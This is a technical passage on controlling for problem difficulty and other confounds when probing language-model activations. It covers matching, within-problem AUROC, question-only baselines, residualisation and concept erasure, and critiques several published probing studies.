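A researcher can also check whether the confound still predicts the label. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* did this for sex and recruitment site, after correcting for them by dropping items, repeating items or using regression. For difficulty, a researcher can fit a difficulty predictor on other problems and test whether its output separates the two matched groups. An AUROC well above 0.5 suggests that the groups may still differ in difficulty, though the predictor may instead be detecting topic,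 as difficulty predictors often do.

A set matched on one measure of difficulty can be unbalanced on another. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated difficulty from the results of 32 models. These estimates correlated at only 0.55 with Codeforces ratings of programming problems and at 0.42 with MATH difficulty levels. At a correlation of 0.55, exact matching on one measure would leave roughly 70% of the variance in the other. A probe could use this remaining variance, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that activations carry different information about difficulty for humans and the model's own success.

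### When the property makes problems hard

Whether matching on difficulty is appropriate depends on why difficulty and the property are related. A causal diagram shows this by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. At least three diagrams could produce the case-analysis table:

| Relationship | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | case analysis ← source → difficulty | One source is a competition archive whose problems are harder and more often need case analysis |
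| Selection | case analysis → inclusion ← difficulty | An editor looks for challenging examples of case analysis and simple examples of everything else |
| Consequence | case analysis → difficulty | Having to consider several cases leads to more mistakes |

If difficulty and case analysis are associated because both depend on a problem's source, matching on difficulty prevents a probe from using difficulty to predict case analysis. The probe could still score above chance by using other traces of the source, such as its style, so the problems need to be matched on source too. If the association exists only because of how an editor selected the problems, matching on difficulty removes it. A score above chance is then evidence that the activations carry information about case analysis, at least for the kinds of problem the editor included.

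If difficulty is a consequence of case analysis, matching can create a new confound. Suppose that half the problems of each kind require a long calculation, which also makes problems harder:

| | Long calculation | Short calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs case analysis | 100 hard | 50 hard, 50 easy |
| Does not need it | 50 hard, 50 easy | 100 easy |

The totals are the same as before, with 150 hard problems in the first row and 50 in the second. In the full set, calculation length is unrelated to case analysis, so a probe that detects only calculation length is right half the time. But after matching on difficulty, all 50 hard problems without case analysis require a long calculation, since nothing else makes them hard, compared with only about 33 of the 50 hard problems with case analysis. Among the easy problems, about 17 of the 50 without case analysis require a long calculation, and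 none of the 50 with case analysis do. A classifier that predicts case analysis whenever the calculation is short is now right 67% of the time.

Matching on calculation length as well removes this confound. It leaves 50 hard problems of each kind with long calculations and 50 easy ones of each kind with short calculations. However, it excludes the 50 hard case-analysis problems with short calculations, which have no counterpart and are hard only because of the case analysis. If the probe still beats chance, the activations carry information about case analysis beyond difficulty and calculation length. If it doesn't, the activations may still carry such information for the excluded problems.

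What counts as a confound also depends on the question. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) gives the example of schizophrenia and substance abuse, either of which can be the target of a brain-imaging study and the other the confound. If the question is whether activations reflect the extra effort that case analysis demands, removing all differences in difficulty would remove part of the target.

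The labelled property is especially likely to affect the probed model's own success. In a study of memorisation, matching on that success would pair hard memorised items with easier new ones. To compare scores within a benchmark, Braun instead measures difficulty by the success of a panel of models that are older than the benchmark or known not to have trained on it. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so it was right about every valid conclusion and wrong about every invalid one. Because the labels for validity and success were therefore identical, no subset matched on success could contain both valid and invalid conclusions, and the probe's score cannot show which of the two properties it detected.

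The difficulty table alone is not enough to determine which diagram is correct, but rewriting the problems can help. Suppose many problems are given an extra condition that rules out some cases, such as "x < 3". If the model then solves more of them, but does not when the extra condition is equally long and rules out no cases, case analysis causes some of the difficulty.

### Discarded problems and lost power

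Matching is possible only where the two groups overlap in difficulty, and the problems that remain may be unusual. Chakma and colleagues compared training gradients, the weight changes that a model's correct answers would produce, for easy and hard problems. Gradients were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among hard ones. But each problem's gradient was averaged over its correct answers, and the median number of correct answers was 8 for hard problems and 65 for easy ones. Using 11 correct answers for every problem reduced the ratio to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 hard problems had at least 11, so the lower ratio covers only the easier of the hard problems. Where there is too little overlap, regression can keep all the problems, but it requires an assumption about how difficulty affects the activations.

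Dropping items can also raise a score. Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from 217 brain scans and controlled for brain size by removing participants until size and gender were nearly uncorrelated. This discarded 46.1% of the participants for one type of scan and 39.6% for the other, yet the classifier often did better. Their simulations suggest that the procedure tends to remove people who are hard to classify. Some of the improvement may be real, because variation in brain size can hide other differences. Drawing problems at random within each cell of the table avoids this kind of selection. Researchers can also score the discarded problems and check that accuracy within each cell is similar for kept and discarded problems.

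With 200 problems instead of 400, the standard deviation of a useless probe's accuracy rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the 5% cutoff at a single layer rises from 54.1% to 55.8%. The probe also has fewer examples to learn from. A lower score after matching could therefore come from the smaller sample rather than from removing differences in difficulty. A random subset of 200 problems with the original mix of difficulty is a fair comparison.

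Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, made this comparison without matching on difficulty. They trained a model on two sets of invented names, one after the other, and fitted probes to detect which set a name came from. To rule out simple explanations, they balanced the probe's training data on six activation statistics, such as the vector's length, and separately on seven measures related to the model's confidence. Using 15 bins for each of the six statistics gives more than 11 million combinations for only 12,800 training names, so most combinations are empty and many names have no match.

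The balanced probes did about as well as probes trained on random subsets of the same size at most of the last ten token positions, and balancing made a clear difference at only two or three. All the probes were tested on the same unbalanced set, so a probe that still relied on the statistics used for balancing could have scored higher because of them. On the other hand, recent training may itself increase confidence, in which case balancing on confidence could have removed some of the signal.

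The same comparison helps interpret a score that falls to chance. In *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth*, a difference in brain activity between two kinds of trial disappeared after the trials were matched on reaction time. The study may have had too little data to detect a small remaining difference, a limitation noted in the paper. But the difference was significantly smaller in the matched trials than in an unmatched subsample, so reaction time explained at least part of it.

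## Comparing several answers to the same problem

Comparing several answers to the same problem holds difficulty exactly constant, which matching different problems does only approximately. If a model answers a problem ten times and is right six times, a predictor that uses only the problem's difficulty must give all ten answers the same score. The comparison works only for properties that vary between attempts. It can't test the case-analysis probe, because every answer to a problem would have the same label, but it can test the claim that a model's activations show, early in its reasoning, whether that attempt will succeed.

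### Predictions from the first few tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested this claim on 1,500 MATH problems, half from levels 1 and 2 and half from levels 4 and 5. Qwen3-8B and a Llama model answered each problem once, with a limit of 512 tokens. David fitted logistic regressions to the final-layer activations of the four most recent tokens at several points in the reasoning. After four tokens, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct. A baseline based on the model's uncertainty about the next token and the text length reached 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that models assess their own chances of success long before they write an answer.

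Difficulty could explain most of this score. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so easy problems account for 72.6% of its correct answers but only 18.0% of its wrong ones. A predictor that used only a problem's group would therefore have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.726 − 0.180) / 2 = 0.77.

The probe also reached 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but the problems in each group still differ in level and topic. The token limit may have made success depend more on difficulty, since 566 answers reached it and many of them probably failed because they ran out of tokens.

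*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 at the end of the first reasoning step, while a classifier based on that step's words reached 0.59.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one solution can contain several answers. The researchers split each solution at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used another model to grade the answer in each part. They then trained small probes, many of them linear, on the activation at the end of each part. AUROC was usually above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, though that test covered only 25 problems. The probes could also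 predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, but they were less accurate the further away the answer was.

Zhang and colleagues used one of these probes to stop the model's reasoning once the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold. This saved about 24% of the tokens on MATH and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The method also did better than stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. But a probe that only predicted difficulty could also beat the fixed rule, by stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones. The saving is therefore not evidence that the probe can tell a correct answer from a wrong one on the same problem.

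### Splitting the AUROC

The pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that AUROC compares can come from the same problem or from different ones. If λ is the share of same-problem pairs, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

Bulut uses this identity in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* to show why a pooled score cannot establish that a probe detects anything about the attempt. Suppose a model answers an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard problem ten times and gets one right. That makes 10 correct and 10 wrong answers, or 100 pairs. A score based only on difficulty ranks them as follows:

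| Correct answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90. Within each problem, all pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. For pairs of answers to different problems, it is 81/82 = 0.988. Since 18 of the 100 pairs compare answers to the same problem, the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

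The share of same-problem pairs shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems of this kind, only 900 of the 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs (0.36%) come from the same problem. Ranking all 900 correctly instead of leaving them tied would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. David's study has one answer per problem, so it has no same-problem pairs.

Measuring the within-problem part requires sampling several answers per problem with some randomness, since always choosing the most probable token gives the same answer. Only problems with both correct and wrong answers are useful. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then k independent answers give an average of k(k − 1)p(1 − p) pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. With four answers, that is 3 pairs when p is 0.5 but only 0.57 when p is 0.95. Confidence intervals should again come from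 resampling whole problems.

### Question-only baselines

A researcher with only one answer per problem can still test whether activations improve on a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses only information available before the model starts to answer. Bulut ran such a test on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline used each problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five statistics about its text, and which model was answering. The full predictor added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the model's average uncertainty and how much its activations changed from one token to the next.

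On 33 answers to held-out problems, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 and the full predictor 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.026 ran from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut had decided to count the result as positive only if the interval excluded zero, so the result was negative, but a gain of 0.1 or more remains possible. The baseline ranked Gemma's 16 answers perfectly, which left no room for improvement on that model. The test used 15 summary numbers instead of a probe on the activations themselves, and such a probe might find information that those numbers miss.

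Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using a public collection of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Each answer's score was the share of the other answers to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. This method used neither the question's text nor any part of the answer being scored, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each with 256 answers from a Llama model, it reached 0.917.

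These scores fall in the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on probes. They make difficulty a plausible explanation for David's 0.84, but they do not prove it, because they come from other models and problems.

Leaving out the answer being scored gives a wrong answer a higher score than a correct answer to the same problem. On the easy problem in the example above, eight of the nine other answers are correct when the scored answer is correct, and all nine are correct when it is wrong. The within-problem AUROC is therefore 0 instead of 0.5. In Bulut's collection, same-problem pairs are too rare for this to matter.

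Other studies also found that activations add little to simple baselines when the target is correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline, which included the question's broad category, but this gain was smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds. The activations beat a word-based classifier by a wider margin, 7.4 points, at separating refusals from made-up answers, so a generally weak probe does not explain the small gain for correctness. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions to logic problems. In their transfer tests, a baseline with four difficulty measures beat every probe on activations from before the answer.

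As with conditional probing, a gain over a question-only baseline could come from a better estimate of difficulty. Comparing answers to the same problem avoids this weakness.

### One probe scored in two ways

A probe with a high pooled AUROC can still be bad at choosing the best of several answers to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues' probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.95 on complete solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. When they sampled 12 answers per problem and kept the one the probe scored highest, it was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For a larger Qwen model, the probe's choice was correct 70% of the time and a random choice 72%.

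Yuan and colleagues also compared the probe's scores for correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both. For four models, the wrong solutions scored worse by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, which corresponds to a within-problem AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. For a fifth, a reasoning model, the wrong solutions scored better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues did not repeat this check for the first reasoning step.

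Bulut tested the first few tokens, using a public collection of 256 answers to each of 128 MATH problems. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Bulut ran the saved answers through a compressed copy of the model to recover the activations, then trained a probe closely following David's method. The pooled score used eight answers per problem. The within-problem score used all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers.

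| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe did as well as David's across problems, but no better than chance within problems. The 95% interval for the within-problem score was 0.466 to 0.527. This score gives more weight to problems with more wrong answers. Weighting by the number of pairs gives 0.515, which is also consistent with chance.

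The pooled score drops quickly with more tokens. Bulut attributes this to the latest tokens' activations carrying less information about the prompt as the answer gets longer. But David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens, so the reconstruction matches the original only at the start. The difference may come from David's limit of 512 tokens, whereas Bulut's answers could run to 32,000. With the shorter limit, it may become clearer as the reasoning goes on whether the model will finish in time.

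#### The signal in three problems

A probe trained on pooled data mostly learns to tell problems apart and may miss weaker differences between attempts, so after seeing the main results, Bulut tried two other methods. One subtracts each problem's average activation before training, which removes differences between problems. A probe trained this way was at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588). From 64 tokens on, it scored between 0.52 and 0.54.

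The other method fits a separate probe for each problem. At four tokens, three of the 22 problems stood out, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning. The third is less convincing because it had only 17 wrong answers, and when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 problems reached as much as 0.76 by chance.

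The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so they have little influence on the average. Bulut found no signal in the problems that the model failed most often.

The within-problem test covers only one model and one kind of task. The compressed copy's most probable next token matched the saved text only 90.6% of the time. An average near 0.5 also doesn't exclude a strong signal in a few problems, as the per-problem probes showed. Bulut did not test activations at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues placed their probes.

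### A signal between answers to logic questions

Kirin found stronger evidence that activations differ between successful and unsuccessful attempts. Ouro-RLTT, the model it used, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions, deciding from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, leaving out answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

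On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC across questions was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens. But proof depth and prompt length together reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and planned a stronger baseline in advance, which combined the token probabilities with six facts about the question. The results were:

- baseline: 0.681
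- activations: 0.683
- both: 0.734

The gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The result also depended on how the software divided the questions into folds. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random variations.

The within-question results on the logic task were clearer. The scores below are within-question AUROCs:

| Model and task | Pairs | Questions | Score | 95% interval |
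|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, held-out questions | 73 | 43 | 0.740 | 0.636–0.831 |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, all questions | 237 | 130 | 0.709 | 0.646–0.767 |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 253 | 93 | 0.53 | 0.450–0.613 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 74 | 0.57 | 0.462–0.673 |

Difficulty cannot explain the scores in the first two rows. The last two rows are unresolved because their intervals include both chance and a moderate effect. On GSM8K, the model made few mistakes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a related model, stated a final answer in only 47% of its attempts. It was mostly still adding invented options to the question's list at the point where Kirin read its activations.

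The probe seems to detect only information that is also available in the text. A word-based classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly. Subhnil and colleagues found a similar overlap across maths problems. Their probe's AUROC was 0.81, and a classifier using 11 features of the written reasoning reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. The difference was below 0.05, which they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful gain.

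The early probe is also less useful once the model has finished several answers. Kirin found that the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the number of answers that agreed, answer length, token probabilities and the question's features.

### Leaks in earlier versions of Kirin's study

These results come from the fourth version of Kirin's paper, which corrects several errors in earlier versions and in a related paper. One was a random split that put examples built from the same item in both training and test sets. In another, the test for a probe that compared two answers always put the better answer first, so the probe could gain accuracy by favouring the first position.

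There was a more serious problem with the claim that the probe predicted success before the model had answered. Earlier versions read the activations up to the line with the final answer, but models often state their conclusion before that line. In an audit of 1,557 logic answers, the text the probe read already contained the correct conclusion in 56% of cases. The probe could therefore have been picking up on whether a stated conclusion was correct instead of predicting success. Comparing answers to the same question would not have exposed this, because some may state their conclusion early while others do not.

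On GSM8K, Kirin tried to prevent such a leak by cutting each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This created a new leak, because the point where the text ended carried information about the label. A correct solution contains the correct number, so the cut often came before its result, while a wrong solution usually continued to the final-answer line. A 224-token limit also made many labels wrong. Under that limit, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, but when Kirin doubled it, 94.2% of the answers that the software could interpret were correct.

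The earlier comparison with surface features was also flawed, because Kirin had reduced the activations and surface features together to a smaller number of dimensions. With 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features, the surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe was in effect a probe on activations alone. The new version reduces only the activations and adds the surface features afterwards.

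### Wrong answers that come early

Bulut and Kirin both found a signal where wrong answers came quickly, although Bulut's average was 0.496 and Kirin's was 0.740. In 78% of Kirin's 237 logic pairs, the correct answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Almost all of the conclusions came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so it was detecting an early sign of haste rather than the conclusion itself. In Bulut's two clearest problems, wrong answers were also far shorter than correct ones.

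If the probes detect haste, the averages should differ as they do. Quick wrong answers were common on the logic questions, but the two problems in Bulut's data contain only 67 of the 2,178 wrong answers. Kirin's GSM8K result also fits. The timing of the conclusion separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53, and the probe did no better. On the logic task, timing reached 0.78.

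This explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. Both researchers examined timing or length only after seeing their main results, and their methods also differ. Kirin averaged activations from several layers over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, while Bulut used only the last four tokens. Applying both probes to the same answers, and comparing only pairs that conclude after a similar number of tokens, would show whether the probes detect anything besides haste. Even a probe that detects only haste predicts something about the attempt and not just the problem, because attempts at the same problem differ in haste.

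It is less clear what the probes of Zhang and colleagues detect at intermediate answers. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem evaluation would substantially reduce the apparent signal there too. The data would allow a within-problem evaluation, since one of the models produced about seven intermediate answers per MATH problem. It would need to control for an answer's position in the reasoning. If a model tends to correct its early mistakes, later answers will be right more often, and a probe could separate correct from wrong answers to the same problem by detecting how far the reasoning has progressed.

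## Subtracting difficulty and other confounds by regression

Regression controls for difficulty while keeping all 400 problems. Matching the problems on difficulty discards half of them, and comparing several answers to one problem cannot test a probe for case analysis. To use regression, the researcher estimates how difficulty changes the activations, subtracts that effect, and fits the probe to what is left. The researcher has to assume a shape for the effect, usually a straight line.

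### Residualisation

Residualisation handles each dimension of the activation separately. For dimension j, the model is

h_j = α_j + β_j c + e_j,

where c is the confound, such as a problem's failure rate, and e_j is whatever the confound does not explain. One fold of the cross-validation runs as follows:

1. Estimate α_j and β_j by least squares from the 320 training problems, for each of the 5,120 dimensions.
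2. Subtract α_j + β_j c from each training activation.
3. Do the same for the 80 test problems, using their own values of c but the coefficients from the training problems.
4. Fit the probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

With several confounds, let C be a matrix with one row per problem, a column of ones and a column for each confound, and let H hold the activations. The coefficients are then

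B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH,

computed from the training rows only, and the residuals are H − CB. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, which decodes properties of images from magnetic recordings of the brain, subtracts eight confounds at once in this way, including luminance and contrast.

Regression handles many confounds better than matching does. With five levels of difficulty, four of prompt length and five sources, matching has to compare examples within 100 groups. A regression needs only 12 coefficients per activation dimension (a constant and 4 + 3 + 4 for the levels), because it assumes that the three effects are additive.

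#### The cost of overlap

When the confound and the label are correlated, residualisation also removes part of the label's own effect. Suppose that needing case analysis adds a to some dimension and being hard adds d. With only two levels of difficulty, the regression subtracts the average of the hard problems from every hard problem and the average of the easy ones from every easy problem. This removes d completely. But three quarters of the hard problems need case analysis, so their average also contains 0.75a, and the average of the easy ones contains 0.25a. Apart from noise, the residuals are:

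| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Needs case analysis | 0.25a | 0.75a |
| Does not need it | −0.75a | −0.25a |

The case-analysis problems now average 0.375a and the others −0.375a, so the difference between them has shrunk from a to 0.75a. The share that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between label and confound. Here r = 0.5. If r were 0.9, only 19% of the difference would remain, and if r were 1, none would. The difference is still a within the hard problems and within the easy ones, so scoring the probe separately at each level of difficulty avoids the shrinkage in the test scores. As with matching, if case analysis makes the problems hard, subtracting difficulty removes part of the property.

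#### Why the coefficients must come from the training problems

Fitting the regression on all 400 problems can push a probe below chance, even though the regression doesn't use the labels. In the extreme case, the confound and the label coincide and the activations are pure noise. The regression then makes each class average exactly zero in every dimension across its training and test problems combined. If the 160 training problems of one class average 0.1 in some dimension, the 40 test problems of that class must average −0.4. The probe learns from the training problems to associate high values with that class, but in the test problems high values indicate the other class.

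Estimating the regression coefficients from the whole dataset, including the test items, introduces a bias that hardly matters in one dimension but adds up over many. In simulations with random data, Snoek and colleagues found that a classifier with 1,000 features had 0% test accuracy when the confound and the label were perfectly correlated. The bias was smaller with weaker correlations or fewer features. When they estimated the coefficients from the training folds alone, accuracy stayed at chance in every condition.

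### Linear concept erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes a confound without needing to know its value for each new item. It applies one fixed transformation to every activation h:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance, P projects onto the directions that vary with the confound, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Erasing a binary confound removes one direction, and erasing a confound with three categories removes at most two. Among all affine transformations that remove all linear information about the confound, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

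Belrose and colleagues also proved that a categorical confound is linearly removed if and only if every category has the same average activation. This means that no linear classifier can predict the category with lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations, for any convex loss, including those of logistic and ridge regression. Residualising on the confound also equalises these averages, so it gives the same guarantee on the data used to fit it.

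When each problem's difficulty is known, residualisation is simpler than LEACE and changes the activations less. LEACE is useful when difficulty is unknown for the prompts on which the probe will run. Its guarantee is exact only for the distribution or data used to fit it, and with 5,120 dimensions and 320 problems it may hold only loosely for new problems. LEACE also removes any part of the label's effect that lies along the deleted directions.

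### What a linear adjustment leaves behind

A straight line cannot remove a curved effect. Suppose there are 300 problems with failure rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that one dimension of the activation equals the square of the failure rate:

| Failure rate | Problems | Needing case analysis | Activation | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.417 | −0.167 |
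| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.083 |

The residual is no longer linearly related to difficulty, but it still distinguishes the medium problems from the rest. A probe that labels the medium problems "case analysis" and the rest "no case analysis" classifies 80 + 80 + 50 = 210 problems correctly, or 70%. No classifier could do better from difficulty alone, so residualisation removed none of the confound's contribution in this case. Treating the three levels as categories would have fixed this, because the regression would then subtract each level's average. With a continuous measure, researchers can add squared terms or fit a more flexible regression. Snoek and colleagues note that their method covers only linear effects.

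#### The gain over a baseline

Researchers can also leave the activations alone and adjust for difficulty afterwards, in a variant of conditional probing. They fit the probe on the original activations and record its score s for each problem while that problem is held out. Then they fit two logistic regressions for the label:

log odds = γ₀ + γ₁ × difficulty,

log odds = γ₀ + γ₁ × difficulty + γ₂ × s.

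The gain is how much better the second regression predicts than the first on problems not used to fit either. If the probe's score mixes case analysis with difficulty, the second regression can subtract the difficulty and use the rest.

Adding difficulty to the probe's inputs and reporting the combined score would not be enough. Snoek and colleagues explain that adding a predictor related to the label tends to raise the score, and that a single score cannot show how much each predictor contributed. The probe's weights don't show this either, because a dimension unrelated to the label can have a large weight, for instance when it cancels noise in another dimension.

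Measuring the gain allows a flexible baseline, because the baseline has only a few inputs. In the example with three levels, a baseline that treats them as categories is already 70% accurate, and the probe adds nothing to it. The researcher needs to model how difficulty relates to one label, instead of to thousands of dimensions. The gain is therefore usually the safer measure for the claim that a property is decodable beyond its confounds. Residualisation is better for producing a probe that relies less on difficulty.

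#### Badly measured difficulty

Neither method can remove differences in difficulty that the researcher did not measure. For example, Di Cicco subtracted the effect of prompt length from activations on coding tasks, but not the effect of the tasks' difficulty tiers.

Even a reasonably good measure of difficulty can leave most of the confound in place. Suppose, as in the matching example, that the recorded tier is wrong for 20% of the problems in every cell of the case-analysis table, and that the activations encode only true difficulty, as 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones. Of the problems recorded as hard, 80% truly are, so the regression subtracts 0.8 from each, leaving 0.2 for the truly hard ones and −0.8 for the others. It subtracts 0.2 from each problem recorded as easy, leaving 0.8 for the truly hard ones and −0.2 for the others. Truly hard problems therefore still have positive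 values and truly easy ones negative values, so a probe can still reach 75% accuracy without any information about case analysis.

Real activations are noisy, and with noise the adjustment does lower the score. But it removes only 36% of the difference between the two groups' averages, which is the square of the 0.6 correlation between recorded and true difficulty. The gain over a baseline is also misleading, because adding the probe to recorded difficulty raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75 even though the probe only measures difficulty better.

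### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo and colleagues used residualisation to argue that probes for the type of reasoning detect only the format of the task. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled each question by its benchmark:

| Benchmark | Label | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | Deductive | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science questions | Inductive | 4 |
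| αNLI, choosing the better explanation of two observations | Abductive | 2 |

They ran Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off, saved the activation of the last prompt token at every layer, and fitted logistic regressions with five-fold cross-validation. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was 100% accurate (p < 0.0002 with 5,000 label shuffles).

In follow-up checks, a probe for each question's source was also 100% accurate, which was inevitable because source and reasoning type divide the questions identically. The reasoning-type probe still separated deductive from inductive questions almost perfectly when all the questions had four options, so the number of options was not the only cue.

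The third check, a classifier that used only the number of options, reportedly reached 33.3% accuracy. That figure is hard to understand, because labelling every two-option question "abductive" and every four-option question "deductive" would be right for 500 of the 750 questions, or 66.7%. A classifier would get 33.3% by giving every question the same label.

In their last and most important check, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the activations from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They fitted new probes to the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

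#### Why the drop was certain

Probe accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model encodes. One dimension of the activation could record the reasoning type perfectly, regardless of format, with a value of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Every LogiQA question would then have a 1, every ARC question a 2 and every αNLI question a 3. A regression on source would predict this dimension exactly, leaving a residual of zero. In the earlier formula, r is 1 and 1 − r² is 0. All three groups of residuals have the same average, apart from a small difference left by the ridge penalty, so a linear probe has practically nothing to learn from them.

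The experiment therefore cannot determine whether the activations encode only the source of each question or also the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, where they write that a regression on source can explain nearly all the variance and may remove genuine signal along with the format. They leave to future work a milder version that would subtract only the number of options and the response length. This caveat undermines the paper's main conclusion, which they state without it.

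Even in the milder version, subtracting the number of options would still remove every average difference between abduction and the other two types, because only the abductive questions have two options. A probe could probably still separate deduction from induction, but logic puzzles and science questions differ enough in topic and vocabulary to explain that.

The paper's description of the labels provides a better argument for its view. ARC questions may require a mixture of reasoning types, so some "inductive" questions probably involve deduction. A probe that detected the reasoning a question requires would misclassify such questions, so a probe with no errors must be following the benchmark. This is good evidence about what that probe learned, though the activations could still contain information about reasoning type that wasn't needed to predict the labels.

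Testing this requires data in which reasoning type is less correlated with source. If 90% of the deductive questions came from one source and 90% of the inductive ones from another, the correlation r between type and source would be 0.8, and 36% of the difference due to reasoning type would remain after the regression. Sahoo and colleagues suggest going further by comparing subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA, or by writing benchmarks in which all types share one format.

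#### Written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues ran two other experiments to support the conclusion independently. In the first, they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types and assigned each response to the most similar one. The assignment matched the benchmark's label in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as evidence that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But if all 750 responses were included, this is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Agreement may also be low because the measure relies on similarity to hand-written descriptions and may miss real differences, as they acknowledge.

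The second experiment steered the model on at most 15 questions that it had answered wrongly. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for two types of reasoning, rescaled and added at layer 32 while the model answered. With this vector, the model solved 40.0% of the questions, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

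With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. The smallest p-value possible with 20 random directions is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could have been significant only if the chosen direction had scored higher than all of them. A test this small could easily miss a real effect. The comparison with random directions is still useful, because without it the 40.0% might have looked like evidence that the direction controls reasoning. Adding two type directions at once made the output incoherent every time, but so did adding pairs of random directions.

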